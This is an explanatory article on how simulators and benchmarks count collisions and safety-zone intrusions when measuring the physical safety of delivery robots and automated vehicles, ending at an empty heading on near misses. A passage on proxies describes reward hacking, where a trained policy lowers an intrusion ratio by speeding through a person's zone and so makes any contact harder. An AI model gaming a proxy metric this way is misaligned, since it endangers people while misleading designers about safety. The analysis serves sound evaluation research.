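# Collisions and safety-zone intrusions as measures of physical safety in simulated human-robot and human-vehicle interaction

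## Physical safety and what a simulated encounter records

Engineers test delivery robots and automated vehicles among simulated people long before testing them near real ones. To quantify physical safety, meaning freedom from bodily injury caused by the machine, they commonly count collisions and safety-zone intrusions. A collision is an event that the simulator records as contact between the machine and a person or object. An intrusion is an entry into a safety zone, a region (usually around the person) that the experimenter designates as off limits to the other party.

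Suppose a delivery robot travelling along a pavement at 1 metre per second passes a simulated pedestrian walking the other way at 1.3 metres per second, with a 10 cm gap between them. The experimenter has set a safety zone that extends 45 cm from the pedestrian's body, and so records no collisions and one intrusion. The 45 cm figure comes from Edward T. Hall, the founder of proxemics (the study of how people use the space between them). He divided distances into intimate, personal, social and public zones, with the intimate zone ending at about 45 cm.

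It is hard to tell from zero collisions and one safety-zone intrusion whether the pedestrian was safe. The robot did not hit the pedestrian, but the collision count does not record whether it had detected them or whether a small stumble would have put a foot under its wheels. The intrusion could have been a reckless pass on an empty pavement or the only possible pass in a narrow corridor.

### Being safe and feeling safe

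Definitions of physical safety usually start from contact. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) requires that no unintended or unwanted contact occur between robot and person. Where the task needs contact, or contact cannot be ruled out, the forces must stay below the thresholds for discomfort or injury. *Tangles* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition at length. A collision count records contacts but not their force.

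The collision count is itself a proxy for injury, which is harder to measure. Benford and colleagues reserve the word "collision" for relatively forceful contact, but a simulator may record a brushed sleeve and a broken shin as the same event. A machine can also hurt someone without touching them. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2025) say that robots should avoid any behaviour that leads people to injure themselves. For example, if a pedestrian jumped off the kerb to get out of a robot's way and twisted an ankle, the collision count for that trial would still be zero.

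Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the machine, regardless of the actual danger. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) treats physical safety as necessary but not sufficient for safe interaction. For example, a worker beside a robot with a sharp tool that moves very fast may be under constant stress even if the system can prevent injury. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling the two absolute and perceived physical safety. People can also feel safer than they are. Francis and colleagues warn that people who have had a robot around for a long time may become more willing to accept risky behaviour from it.

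Researchers cannot measure perceived safety directly with simulated pedestrians, because the usual methods need real people. The literature survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) describes four: questionnaires, physiological measurements, observation of behaviour, and devices on which people enter their reactions directly. Francis and colleagues therefore regard the computed measures of a robot's social behaviour as proxies for what a survey of people would have found.

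An intrusion count can therefore be used to measure physical safety or comfort, and researchers differ over which they mean. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) classes collisions under physical safety, and time spent in a person's zone under compliance and comfort. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on navigation programs that work across different robots, includes entries within 0.45 m of a person in its "collision count", as a proxy for the risk of physical collision. Under that scoring, the delivery robot could be given one collision even though it touched nobody.

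### Collisions, near misses and intrusions

Road-safety research uses the term "near miss" for dangerous encounters that stop short of contact, which is not the same as an intrusion. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a nested hierarchy. Interactions are ordinary encounters between road users. Conflicts are interactions that approach a collision under some model of how the parties move, and near misses are conflicts severe enough, by a threshold the analyst sets, to deserve a closer look. A common measure is time to collision, the time until contact if both parties keep their present speed and direction.

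A safety-zone intrusion depends only on where two bodies are at one moment, not on a forecast of their movement. A delivery robot and a pedestrian moving along parallel lines 10 cm apart would never touch if both kept going, so their time to collision is undefined, and an analyst using that measure alone would find no conflict. A van that brakes hard and stops two metres short of a child does not enter a 45 cm zone around the child, though most people would call it a near miss. When someone sits down on a bench beside a parked robot, the robot is inside that person's zone for as long as they sit there, even though the person approached the robot.

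If all these events lie on one scale, frequent mild ones should carry some information about rare severe ones. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) treats every conflict as a potential collision, and every collision as a conflict until it became unavoidable. Researchers disagree about this, and *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) notes that some consider conflicts and crashes mutually exclusive. Even if the events do share a scale, a count of near misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash, as Salah and colleagues point out. Estimating that probability takes a further statistical step.

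### What the simulator holds

A simulator stores a position and a velocity for each body. The simplest programs treat a robot as a point or as a disc seen from above, while others use cylinders or a mesh, which represents the machine's full shape as a surface of many small flat pieces. If a delivery robot and a pedestrian are both discs with a radius of 30 cm, they touch when their centres are 60 cm apart. At close range, the choice of shape affects the result. *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (2026) studies a wheeled robot steered by model predictive control (MPC), which keeps re-planning a short stretch ahead. The paper tests whether a pedestrian's personal space overlaps the flat outline of the robot's base and wheels. It does not count parts that exist only in the robot's mesh, and it describes the overlaps as "geometric proximity outcomes, not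 physical contacts".

A simulation advances time in steps. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), for example, the lengthwise and sideways distances between vehicle and pedestrian are recorded every 0.1 seconds, along with the pedestrian's velocity. What happens between two records is not recorded unless the program calculates it. At that step length, the delivery robot and the pedestrian come 23 cm closer between records, and a car at 10 metres per second travels a full metre. Soni and Fox (2026) faced an extreme form of this problem in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They model a crossing as a game in which car and pedestrian advance one or two squares per turn, and they mark two squares on each path as the crash area because a player moving two at a time could skip over a single square. Their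 game has a single crash penalty, which covers both physical contact and invasion of personal space without contact.

An episode is one simulated trial, which runs from the start position until the goal is reached, a failure occurs or time runs out. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) gives the robot 50 seconds to reach the goal. *FLUX* allows 120 seconds and also ends the episode if the robot gets stuck, defined as moving less than 10 cm in more than two seconds.

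Researchers mostly report rates over many episodes. The collision rate is the share of episodes with at least one collision, so an episode with five collisions counts the same as an episode with one. The intrusion ratio is the share of time steps that the machine spends inside the safety zone. Some researchers instead report the share spent outside it. *SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulator for robots among pedestrians, reports the share of steps in which the nearest person is at least 0.5 m away, so a higher figure is better. The delivery robot spends roughly 0.7 seconds, or seven steps of 0.1 seconds, within 45 cm of the pedestrian's body, which gives an intrusion ratio of 3.5% in a 20-second episode. The ratio would be the same whether the gap during those seven steps was 40 cm or 1 cm. Francis and colleagues caution against plain averages over steps for a related reason: some moments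 of a task matter more than others.

The machine's policy is a program, often a trained neural network, that computes the next movement from sensor readings. In reinforcement learning, a formula written by the designer calculates numerical rewards during each episode, such as a bonus for reaching the goal, a large penalty for a collision and a smaller penalty for coming near a person. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

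The people are probably the least reliable part of these simulations. Some simulated pedestrians replay recorded walks and react to nothing, while others follow a formula. In the social force model, a goal pulls each pedestrian along while nearby people push it away. In ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each party makes half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the default pedestrian walks mostly straight and responds little to an approaching vehicle, according to *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026). That paper and *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) both replace it with a more lifelike model. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* uses separate learned pedestrian policies for encounters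 with automated vehicles and with human drivers.

Collision counts therefore depend on the pedestrian's behavior as well as the robot's. A careless robot will record no collisions with a pedestrian who always steps aside, while a pedestrian who never does may walk into a careful robot from behind. Francis and colleagues relay reports of a similar effect outside simulators, in which robots that had a good record around their development team then ran into visitors, probably because the team had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way.

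### Centre distance and surface distance

The "10 cm gap" also needs pinning down. Centre distance is the gap between the midpoints of two bodies, and surface distance is the gap between their nearest surfaces. For two discs,

surface distance = centre distance − (radius of robot + radius of person).

The delivery robot passes the pedestrian at a centre distance of 70 cm. Each body is a disc with a 30 cm radius, so the gap between them is 10 cm, which counts as an intrusion into the 45 cm safety zone. If the experimenter had measured the zone between centres, the same pass would not have counted. The robot could not then have intruded without first hitting the pedestrian, because the discs touch at a centre distance of 60 cm.

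Pandey and colleagues compute the distance between the robot's position and the person's, which is a distance between centres. Traffic research often does the same. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* criticises the usual measures for tracking only the vehicle's centre of mass and ignoring its real dimensions. The error is a few tens of centimetres for a small robot, but a pedestrian touching the front bumper of a 4.5-metre car would be recorded as more than two metres away.

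Simulators also use different rules to detect contact, so the same pass can count as a miss in one and a collision in another. *PEDRA* (2025), a test of how realistically video generators depict pedestrians, counts a collision whenever two pedestrians come within 0.1 m of each other. If that distance is measured between surfaces, the delivery robot's pass is exactly at the threshold.

### When a proxy is a good one

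A good proxy rises and falls with its target. More strictly, deliberately lowering the proxy must also lower the target.

Medical researchers have worked for decades on when one measure can stand in for an outcome, because they would rather measure blood pressure now than wait years for heart attacks. Under the reporting checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a stand-in should be strongly associated with the outcome, and there should be evidence that a treatment's effect on the stand-in goes together with its effect on the outcome. Drug regulators, through their International Conference on Harmonisation, also look for a plausible biological path from the stand-in to the outcome, according to *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. Road safety has closely similar criteria.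 *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two principles for near-crashes, which are that they should have similar causes to crashes and that the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated.

Even if intrusions and collisions are correlated across scenes, reducing one may not reduce the other. A robot will probably intrude and collide more in a packed station hall than in an empty one, so both counts rise with crowding. If a designer then changes one robot's policy in one hall so that it intrudes less, the effect on collisions depends on how it does so. If the robot leaves people more room, collisions should fall. But the intrusion ratio measures time, so the robot can also lower it by moving through the zone faster. If the delivery robot doubled its speed just for the pass, it would spend about five steps in the zone instead of seven, which would improve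 the ratio but make any contact harder.

Training favours shortcuts of this kind. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the term reward hacking for cases where a policy scores well on a proxy through behaviour the designer never intended. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic. Average speed seems a fair proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed can leave commuters worse off than ordinary drivers would. Including personal distance in a robot's reward, as in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, carries the same risk in principle. A low intrusion figure from such a policy is good evidence that training worked, but weaker evidence of anything else,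 including physical safety.

Porter, Kersavage and colleagues argue in *Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data* that a road measure without an established link to crashes cannot be assumed to show even the relative safety of two designs. Safety-zone intrusions would have to be linked separately to collisions, injuries and how people feel. A simulator can supply evidence about collisions, since it records them alongside the intrusions, but evidence about injuries and feelings must come from elsewhere.

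## How simulators count collisions

An experimenter needs a trustworthy collision count to check intrusions against collisions. That count depends on the program's test for contact between two bodies, called a detection rule, and on how the experimenter adds up the contacts.

### Overlapping shapes

Under the simplest rule, a simulator compares positions and records a collision when two shapes overlap. For the delivery robot and the pedestrian, this means a centre distance of 60 cm or less. Driving simulators often apply the same rule to rectangles called bounding boxes. If the threshold is wider than the bodies, as in *FLUX*, the simulator counts some intrusions as collisions.

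A program that checks for overlap only once per step can miss a collision between checks, letting the objects pass through each other. Suppose two discs, each with a radius of 0.3 m, approach head-on at a closing speed of 15 m/s, and the program checks every 0.1 s. The discs move 1.5 m relative to each other between checks, but they overlap for only 1.2 m of that movement, from 0.6 m before their centres meet to 0.6 m after. If the timing of the checks is random, the program misses one collision in five on average.

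Glancing hits are easier to miss because the discs overlap for less of the path. If the two centres would pass 50 cm apart, the discs overlap along about 66 cm of the path, and the program misses the collision 56% of the time. At walking speed, the delivery robot and the pedestrian come 23 cm closer between checks, so the program can miss only grazes in which the discs overlap by about a centimetre or less.

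The usual remedy is to test the whole movement instead of its endpoints. Let **p** be the position of one centre relative to the other at the start of a step, and **v** their relative velocity. If both bodies move in straight lines, their centres are closest at time

t = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

limited to the range from zero to the length of the step. The program then compares the distance at that time, |**p** + t**v**|, with the sum of the radii. This catches every overlap during the step, provided the bodies really do move in straight lines.

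A finer time step does not correct collision counts if the simulated bodies have the wrong outline. Many delivery-sized robots carry a laser scanner at ankle height, which detects a person's shins but not the toes of their shoes. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) built the LegNav simulator, which gives each pedestrian two moving feet with rectangular shoes 30 cm long. The robot is a disc with a 20 cm radius, and a collision occurs when the disc meets a shoe.

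One navigation policy trained among pedestrians with shoes and another among ordinary disc-shaped ones, and both were then tested among the first kind. The first policy reached its goal in 95.1% of episodes and the second in 73.1%, mostly because the second collided far more often. Besides the difference in outline, the second policy had never received laser readings from separate legs before the test, so some of its collisions probably came from unfamiliar sensor data.

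### Contact reports from a physics engine

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates forces and stops solid bodies from passing through each other. It has to find contacts to do this, so an experimenter can read them from its output. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) uses the engine's reports as the answer key for TouchSafeBench, which tests whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can tell from camera images that a robot has hit something or is about to.

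TouchSafeBench contains 2,940 indoor episodes from Habitat 3.0, a simulator of homes with robots and people in them. It records at every step whether the robot is touching the person, an object, or the walls and furniture. It records contact with a person only as yes or no, without measuring force. Some recorded contacts are very hard to see. When an expert judged clips from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, contact with walls and furniture was the hardest category, partly because light contact left no visible trace.

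An engine finds contact only between the collision shapes that the designer has attached to the bodies, and these are usually simpler than the visible surfaces. Its counters can also miss a contact that has stopped the robot. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests delivery robots in a simulated city that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5, and it takes its collision counts from the engine's contact counters. If something blocks a move but the counter has not changed, the program attributes the blockage to a nearby person or object and adds a collision.

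Experimenters can discard light contacts if the engine also calculates the strength of an impact. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* describes an early benchmark that counted a collision with a vehicle only if the impact exceeded a threshold. This brings the count closer to actual damage, but the right threshold depends on who or what is hit, because a bump too weak to dent a car could still knock a pedestrian over.

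### Steps that the floor map cuts short

Many indoor navigation tests do not simulate contact forces on the robot at all. In Habitat, for example, a robot can move on a navigation mesh, a map of the floor on which a cylinder of the robot's size can stand. If a forward step would take the robot off the mesh, the simulator shortens the step and records a collision. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, give the exact test:

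|**p′** − **p**|² + 10⁻⁵ < |**p\*** − **p**|²

Here **p** is the starting point, **p\*** is the point the robot would have reached if nothing had been in the way, and **p′** is the point it actually reached, all in metres. A step counts as a collision if it ends closer to its starting point than the command required. The small constant stops rounding errors from counting as collisions. For a 25 cm step, any shortfall of more than about 0.02 mm is a collision.

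The rule is therefore very sensitive to walls and furniture, but it detects nothing that is missing from the mesh, including moving people. Only forward steps can trigger it, so turning on the spot never counts as a collision. It can also record a collision where there is no visible surface, because some mesh edges do not correspond to anything a camera or depth sensor would detect. Because no bodies make contact, the rule gives no force or impact speed.

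After the simulator shortens the step, one setting lets the robot slide along the obstacle, while another blocks the step and leaves the robot roughly where it was. Sliding has been the standard setting in this field, and it lets robots hit obstacles with little loss of progress. For example, a robot that drives into a wall at a shallow angle keeps most of its forward movement and continues down the corridor.

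### Steps that go nowhere

Some programs cannot read the simulator's collision flag, so they infer contact from movement. The version that Pham and colleagues reproduce counts a collision when the robot moves less than 0.1 mm after a forward command.

The movement rule, which counts a collision when the robot moves less than 0.1 mm, detects a robot that is stuck but misses one that slides. If a robot touching a wall takes a 25 cm step into it, at 30 degrees to the surface, it slides about 22 cm along the wall. Habitat's inequality registers a collision because the step is 3 cm short, but the movement rule does not. To trigger the movement rule on a flat wall, the robot would have to push within about 0.02 degrees of a right angle to the surface. In practice, it would usually have to wedge itself into a corner.

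Pham and colleagues measured the effect of these choices with VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. They ran six existing navigation programs through 1,839 episodes each, once with sliding and once with blocking. An episode succeeded if the robot stopped within 3 m of its goal. The episodes included no moving people, so every contact was with walls, furniture or other fixed parts of the building.

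| Program | Success with sliding | Success with blocking | Successful episodes with contact (sliding) | Contact episodes that the movement rule missed (sliding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 77.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 85.0% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 87.6% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 80.3% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 83.9% |
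| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 85.4% |

With sliding enabled, the robots touched something in 38.5 to 56.8% of the episodes they completed successfully. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact. The first contact typically came a third to halfway through the episode.

When the robots could not slide, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Depending on the program, 44 to 91% of the successes with contact became failures, compared with 11 to 42% of the contact-free ones. OmniNav dropped from first place to third. Pham and colleagues found the setting reported in only three of the papers they surveyed, so it is hard to compare published success rates in this field, let alone infer physical safety from them.

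The movement rule missed 78% to 88% of the episodes in which Habitat's own test found contact. For ETP-R1, it would have counted contact in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%. An experimenter who used the rule with sliding enabled would conclude that the robot rarely touched anything.

### Steps, events and episodes

After a simulator detects contact, the experimenter has to decide how to count it. If the delivery robot leans against a wall for three seconds and the simulator checks every 0.1 seconds, the contact can be counted as 30 collision steps, one continuous collision event or one episode with a collision. All three counts are correct, but a robot can improve on one without improving on another.

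Pham and colleagues added a collision guard to the navigation programs. The guard uses depth readings and a record of places where the robot got stuck to cancel forward steps that would probably hit something, then turns the robot towards free space. With blocking, the guard cut the CMA program's collision steps from 299.8 to 6.3 per episode, a fall of 98%, but collision events rose from 3.63 to 5.78 per episode. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without touching anything rose only from 9.3% to 12.7%.

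The guard increased the number of collision events because, without it, CMA pressed against the same obstacle for hundreds of steps, which counted as a single event. With the guard, it touched the obstacle briefly, turned, tried again and sometimes touched it again, which counted as another event. Brief contact would be better for a person than sustained pressing, but an experimenter who looked only at the number of events would think the guard had made the robot more dangerous.

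Counting events also requires deciding when one event ends and the next begins. A robot that scrapes along a bumpy wall loses contact for a moment and regains it. Wang and colleagues tried several rules for merging such contacts in TouchSafeBench, which runs at 30 steps per second. When they merged contacts less than 5 steps apart, they found 16,289 collisions with walls and furniture. Raising the threshold to 50 steps reduced the count to 6,343 in the same recordings. They settled on 30 steps, which gave 8,428.

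The collision rate avoids the merging problem, but it cannot rise any further once every episode includes a collision. In TouchSafeBench, the robot touches walls or furniture in all 1,470 episodes in which it follows a walking person. The rate for such contact is therefore 100% whichever gap the experimenter chooses, and would still be 100% if the robot hit the walls twice as often.

Because the collision rate can't exceed 100%, it becomes less able to distinguish between robots well before every episode contains a collision. On a 100 m route, a delivery robot that bumps into someone once every 50 m on average would have at least one collision in about 86% of episodes, if the bumps are independent. A robot that bumps into people twice as often would have a collision rate of about 98%. The collision rate is therefore more useful for comparing robots that seldom hit anything than for comparing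 those that often do.

Some experimenters divide the number of collisions by distance instead. Xu and colleagues also report collisions per 100 m of progress along the route, which stops a robot from looking safe merely because it barely moved. In one of their experiments, a small vision-language model without special training had 17.8 collisions per 100 m, and a version trained in the simulator had 2.0.

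### When the first contact ends the episode

Many simulators end an episode at the first collision. This makes sense for a crash that would disable the machine or seriously injure someone, and it prevents long contacts from inflating the count, but it also means the episode doesn't show what would have happened next.

In TouchSafeBench, an episode ends when the robot touches the person, which happened in 2,159 of the 2,940 episodes (73.4%). Episodes continue after contact with a wall, so a single episode can contain dozens of wall contacts but at most one contact with a person. The totals therefore cannot show whether the robot is more likely to hit a wall or a person in a given minute.

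*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, uses a stricter rule still. It ends an episode as a failure at any breach of a safety constraint, and defines the collision rate as the share of episodes that end in a collision. In one set of tasks, the arm had to avoid a human hand holding an object. A control program called π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of these episodes and collided in 10.0%, so most of the failures involved no collision. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues observed arms that halted, wavered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object.

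An arm that freezes halfway through its task has less opportunity to hit anyone, so its low collision rate is partly a result of not finishing the task. The same effect appears in LegNav. An older planning method, the dynamic window approach, had the lowest rate of active collisions (mostly those the robot drove into) at 0.9% of episodes, but it ran out of time in 20.1%. The best learned policy had an active collision rate of 3.3% and ran out of time in 0.7% of episodes. It is not obvious which of the two would injure fewer people per completed task.

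### Collisions while the machine is thinking

Simulators often pause while the robot's program computes its next action. This hardly matters if the computation takes a few milliseconds, but a large vision-language model can take many seconds, during which real pedestrians would keep walking.

Xu and colleagues used RT-SAFE to test models both with the simulated world paused while they computed and with it running. They had eight vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, steer a delivery robot along 36 routes through simulated cities with pedestrians, cars and obstacles. The models received camera images and chose actions such as moving 2 m ahead, turning or waiting for a second. Each model completed every route once in each condition.

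The robot averaged 3.31 collisions per episode with the world paused and 40.68 with it running, about twelve times as many. The share of episodes in which it reached its destination hardly changed, at 91.3% and 94.1%, but the share in which it arrived without any collision, traffic violation or contact with a hazard such as an oil patch fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the pause. The instructions for the running world told the models that their surroundings would keep changing and to be cautious, and most models chose shorter moves. Shorter moves require more decisions, and each decision adds another wait among moving pedestrians. The twelvefold increase therefore reflects both the running world and the models' response to the new instructions.

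The figure of 40.68 can also include repeated collisions with the same person. The program reads the engine's contact counter before and after each computation and each action, and adds every increase to the total, so a rise of three in one interval counts as three collisions. It has no waiting period after a contact and does not check whether the same person is involved, so a pedestrian who keeps walking against a stationary robot can add several collisions. Xu and colleagues describe this method in their appendix but do not report the number of separate encounters.

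Most of the increase came from long waits. In the running world, 34.31 of the 40.68 collisions happened while the model was computing. The models took 18.9 seconds per decision on average and made about 60 decisions per episode, so the robot waited roughly 19 minutes per episode for instructions, with about one recorded contact every 33 seconds of waiting. Across the eight models, response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93.4% of the variation in collisions. This supports the view that slow computation is dangerous in a crowd, but the same pattern would appear if the simulator counted one long contact as several collisions.

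Collisions with vehicles, the most serious kind, did not increase when the world kept running. RT-SAFE ends an episode as soon as the robot touches a vehicle, which happened in 25 of the 288 episodes with the world paused and in 17 with it running. These collisions accounted for every failure in both conditions, so the robot reached its destination slightly more often with the world running, even though that condition had twelve times as many collisions in total. Using the total to measure injury risk would treat a pedestrian bumping into a waiting robot as equal in severity to a car hitting the robot.

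### Active and passive collisions

Researchers often distinguish active collisions, which the machine causes, from passive ones, in which the person walks into the machine. Simulators cannot measure causation directly, so each uses its own rule to tell them apart.

RT-SAFE sorts collisions by timing. A collision is passive if it happens while the model is computing and active if it happens while the robot carries out an action or recovers from an earlier collision. LegNav uses speed and position instead. It counts a collision as active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 metres per second and the pedestrian is within a 90-degree sector extending 1.5 metres in front of it. Every other collision with a pedestrian is passive.

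The two rules can classify the same collision in opposite ways. Suppose the delivery robot drives past a pedestrian at 1 metre per second and its side clips their foot. In RT-SAFE this is an active collision because the robot was carrying out a move. In LegNav it is passive if the pedestrian was more than 45 degrees to the left or right of the robot's heading, even if the pedestrian was standing still.

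Neither rule fully captures responsibility. A robot that stops in a doorway for 40 seconds to compute its next move has arguably caused the collisions that follow, but RT-SAFE classes them as passive. When Xu and colleagues set the models to reason for longer, active collisions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, while passive collisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The robot's moves became slightly safer, but the extra waiting added more collisions than the safer moves prevented.

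Using the labels in training can also shape the robot's behaviour. In LegNav, the policy loses 50 points for an active collision with a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a wall or obstacle, 9 for running out of time and 3.5 for a passive collision. Maximising this score should therefore favour being bumped from behind over running out of time. Passive collisions ended only 0.9% of the best policy's test episodes, so this does not seem to have caused much trouble, but counting only active collisions would miss such a problem.

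The name of a collision rate can be misleading. LegNav's "active collision rate" combines active collisions with pedestrians and collisions with static obstacles, so the best policy's 3.3% doesn't show what share of the collisions involved pedestrians.

### Scores and fault in driving benchmarks

Driving benchmarks usually include collisions in an overall score. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs in the CARLA simulator, multiplies the share of a route that the car completes by a penalty for its infractions. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the score by 0.50, and each collision with another vehicle by 0.60. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* still applied a coefficient at every infraction, but the routes had grown to 7 to 10 km with many difficult situations, so most programs scored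 close to zero and were hard to tell apart.

The formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds the infractions up instead:

penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. If the coefficient for some type is 1, then one, two and three infractions of that type give penalties of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Repeated halving would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

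The change affects which behaviour scores best. With repeated halving, a car that hits one pedestrian per kilometre on a 10 km route would score 0.05 if it stopped for good after the first kilometre and about 0.001 if it finished, having hit ten pedestrians. With the new formula and a coefficient of 1, it would score 0.05 for stopping and 0.09 for finishing. The old formula was difficult to use for ranking, but the new one can give a dangerous car a higher score for driving on. With either formula, the overall score is a poor measure of physical safety unless the collision counts are published next to it.

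A low collision rate on one set of routes may not hold on another. The driving program Interfuser had zero collisions per kilometre on the CARLA Leaderboard but 5.24 per kilometre in *HABIT* (2026), a benchmark that adds more varied pedestrian behaviour to the same simulator.

CARLA's formula has no term for fault. Fault is central in nuPlan, a benchmark that tests driving programs in recorded traffic. Most of the other road users there simply repeat what they did in the recording. If the program brakes earlier than the original driver, the recorded car behind may drive straight into it, and it would be unfair to blame the program. So the benchmark penalises a collision, meaning an intersection of two bounding boxes, only if the car was at fault. The car is at fault if

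- it hits something stationary,
- its front hits a moving road user, or
- something hits its side while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane.

A car with no at-fault collisions gets the full collision score of 1. One at-fault collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, reduces the score to 0.5, and one with a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle reduces it to 0.

Such rules need precise cut-offs. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents a similar score for open-source driving software, counts a car as stopped below 0.05 metres per second and uses an angle of 150 degrees to decide whether an object is behind it. LegNav counts its robot as stopped at 0.1 metres per second.

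If a pedestrian steps off the kerb into the side of a car that is keeping to its lane, the car's collision score stays at 1. If the pedestrian steps out half a second earlier and is hit by the front bumper, the score is 0, even if no driver could have stopped in time. The pedestrian could be badly hurt in both cases, though this may still be a reasonable way to rank driving programs.

Counting only at-fault collisions also complicates comparison with intrusions. A safety-zone count normally includes every entry into the zone, even when the person walked up to the machine. The two counts will therefore differ partly because the collision count leaves out collisions that people cause. The fair comparison is between intrusions and all recorded contacts between the machine and people, with fault listed separately.

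## Why experiments count intrusions into a safety zone

Studies still measure collisions more often than intrusions. In *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) surveyed research on robots that use reinforcement learning to move among people. Success rate was the most common measure, used in 65% of the studies, followed by collision rate in 57%, separation distance in 30%, and comfort or intrusion measures in 27%. They define success as reaching the goal in time without a collision, so collisions probably affect the results of more than 57% of the studies.

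The two distance figures, 30% and 27%, are harder to interpret. Kabir and Mysorewala do not define separation distance, and a study can report both kinds of measure, so the sum of the two figures does not show that distances are as popular as collisions. They also write that most of the papers use comfort measures, which is hard to reconcile with 27%. Their sample runs from 2017 to 2025 and comes from searches for phrases such as "socially-aware" and "deep reinforcement learning", so it is weak evidence about hand-written planners or automated cars. They give its size only as over 100. If the sample is 103 papers, which fits the percentages, the gap between 30% and 27% is three papers.

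Francis and colleagues recommend reporting both collisions and intrusions. They class collisions as a measure of success, and the share of a trajectory spent close to a person as a measure of quality and social behaviour. The arguments for using intrusions as evidence of physical safety are mostly statistical and practical.

### Collisions are rare

Collisions are rare under a good policy, so experiments have to estimate the collision rate from only a few events. Suppose the delivery robot collides in 10 of 500 episodes. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If it collides in none of the 500, the true rate could still be about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes). At that rate, a robot making 50 trips a day would hit something every three or four days.

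Comparing two policies takes even more episodes. The number needed for each policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 episodes per policy. If the same robot intrudes on someone in 40% of episodes and a new policy halves that to 20%, about 80 episodes are enough.

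This argument matters more when episodes are slow. The models in RT-SAFE needed about 19 minutes of computation per episode with the world running, so 2,300 episodes in a row would take about a month. In a simple simulator that draws people as discs, the same number may take only minutes, so the argument has little force there.

The saving is real only if intrusions and collisions have common causes. When the zone surrounds the person's body, every collision with a person is also an intrusion, so

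collision rate = intrusion rate × share of intruding episodes that include a collision.

Suppose the old policy intrudes in 40% of episodes and hits someone in 5% of those. An engineer then makes the robot swing wider around everyone it detects. Intrusions fall to 20% of episodes, but collisions don't fall, because they all involved people the robot had failed to detect. The robot now hits someone in 10% of the episodes with an intrusion. Both policies have a collision rate of 2%, but an experiment that counts intrusions over 80 episodes per policy would probably make the new one look safer.

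Measuring the second factor, the share of intruding episodes that end in a collision, means counting collisions again. Ten collisions in 200 intruding episodes give a share of 5%, with an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%, which is proportionally as wide as the interval for the collision rate itself. Counting intrusions therefore saves work only when someone has already measured that share on many episodes and has good reason to think it is the same for the policies being compared.

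### Near misses on the road

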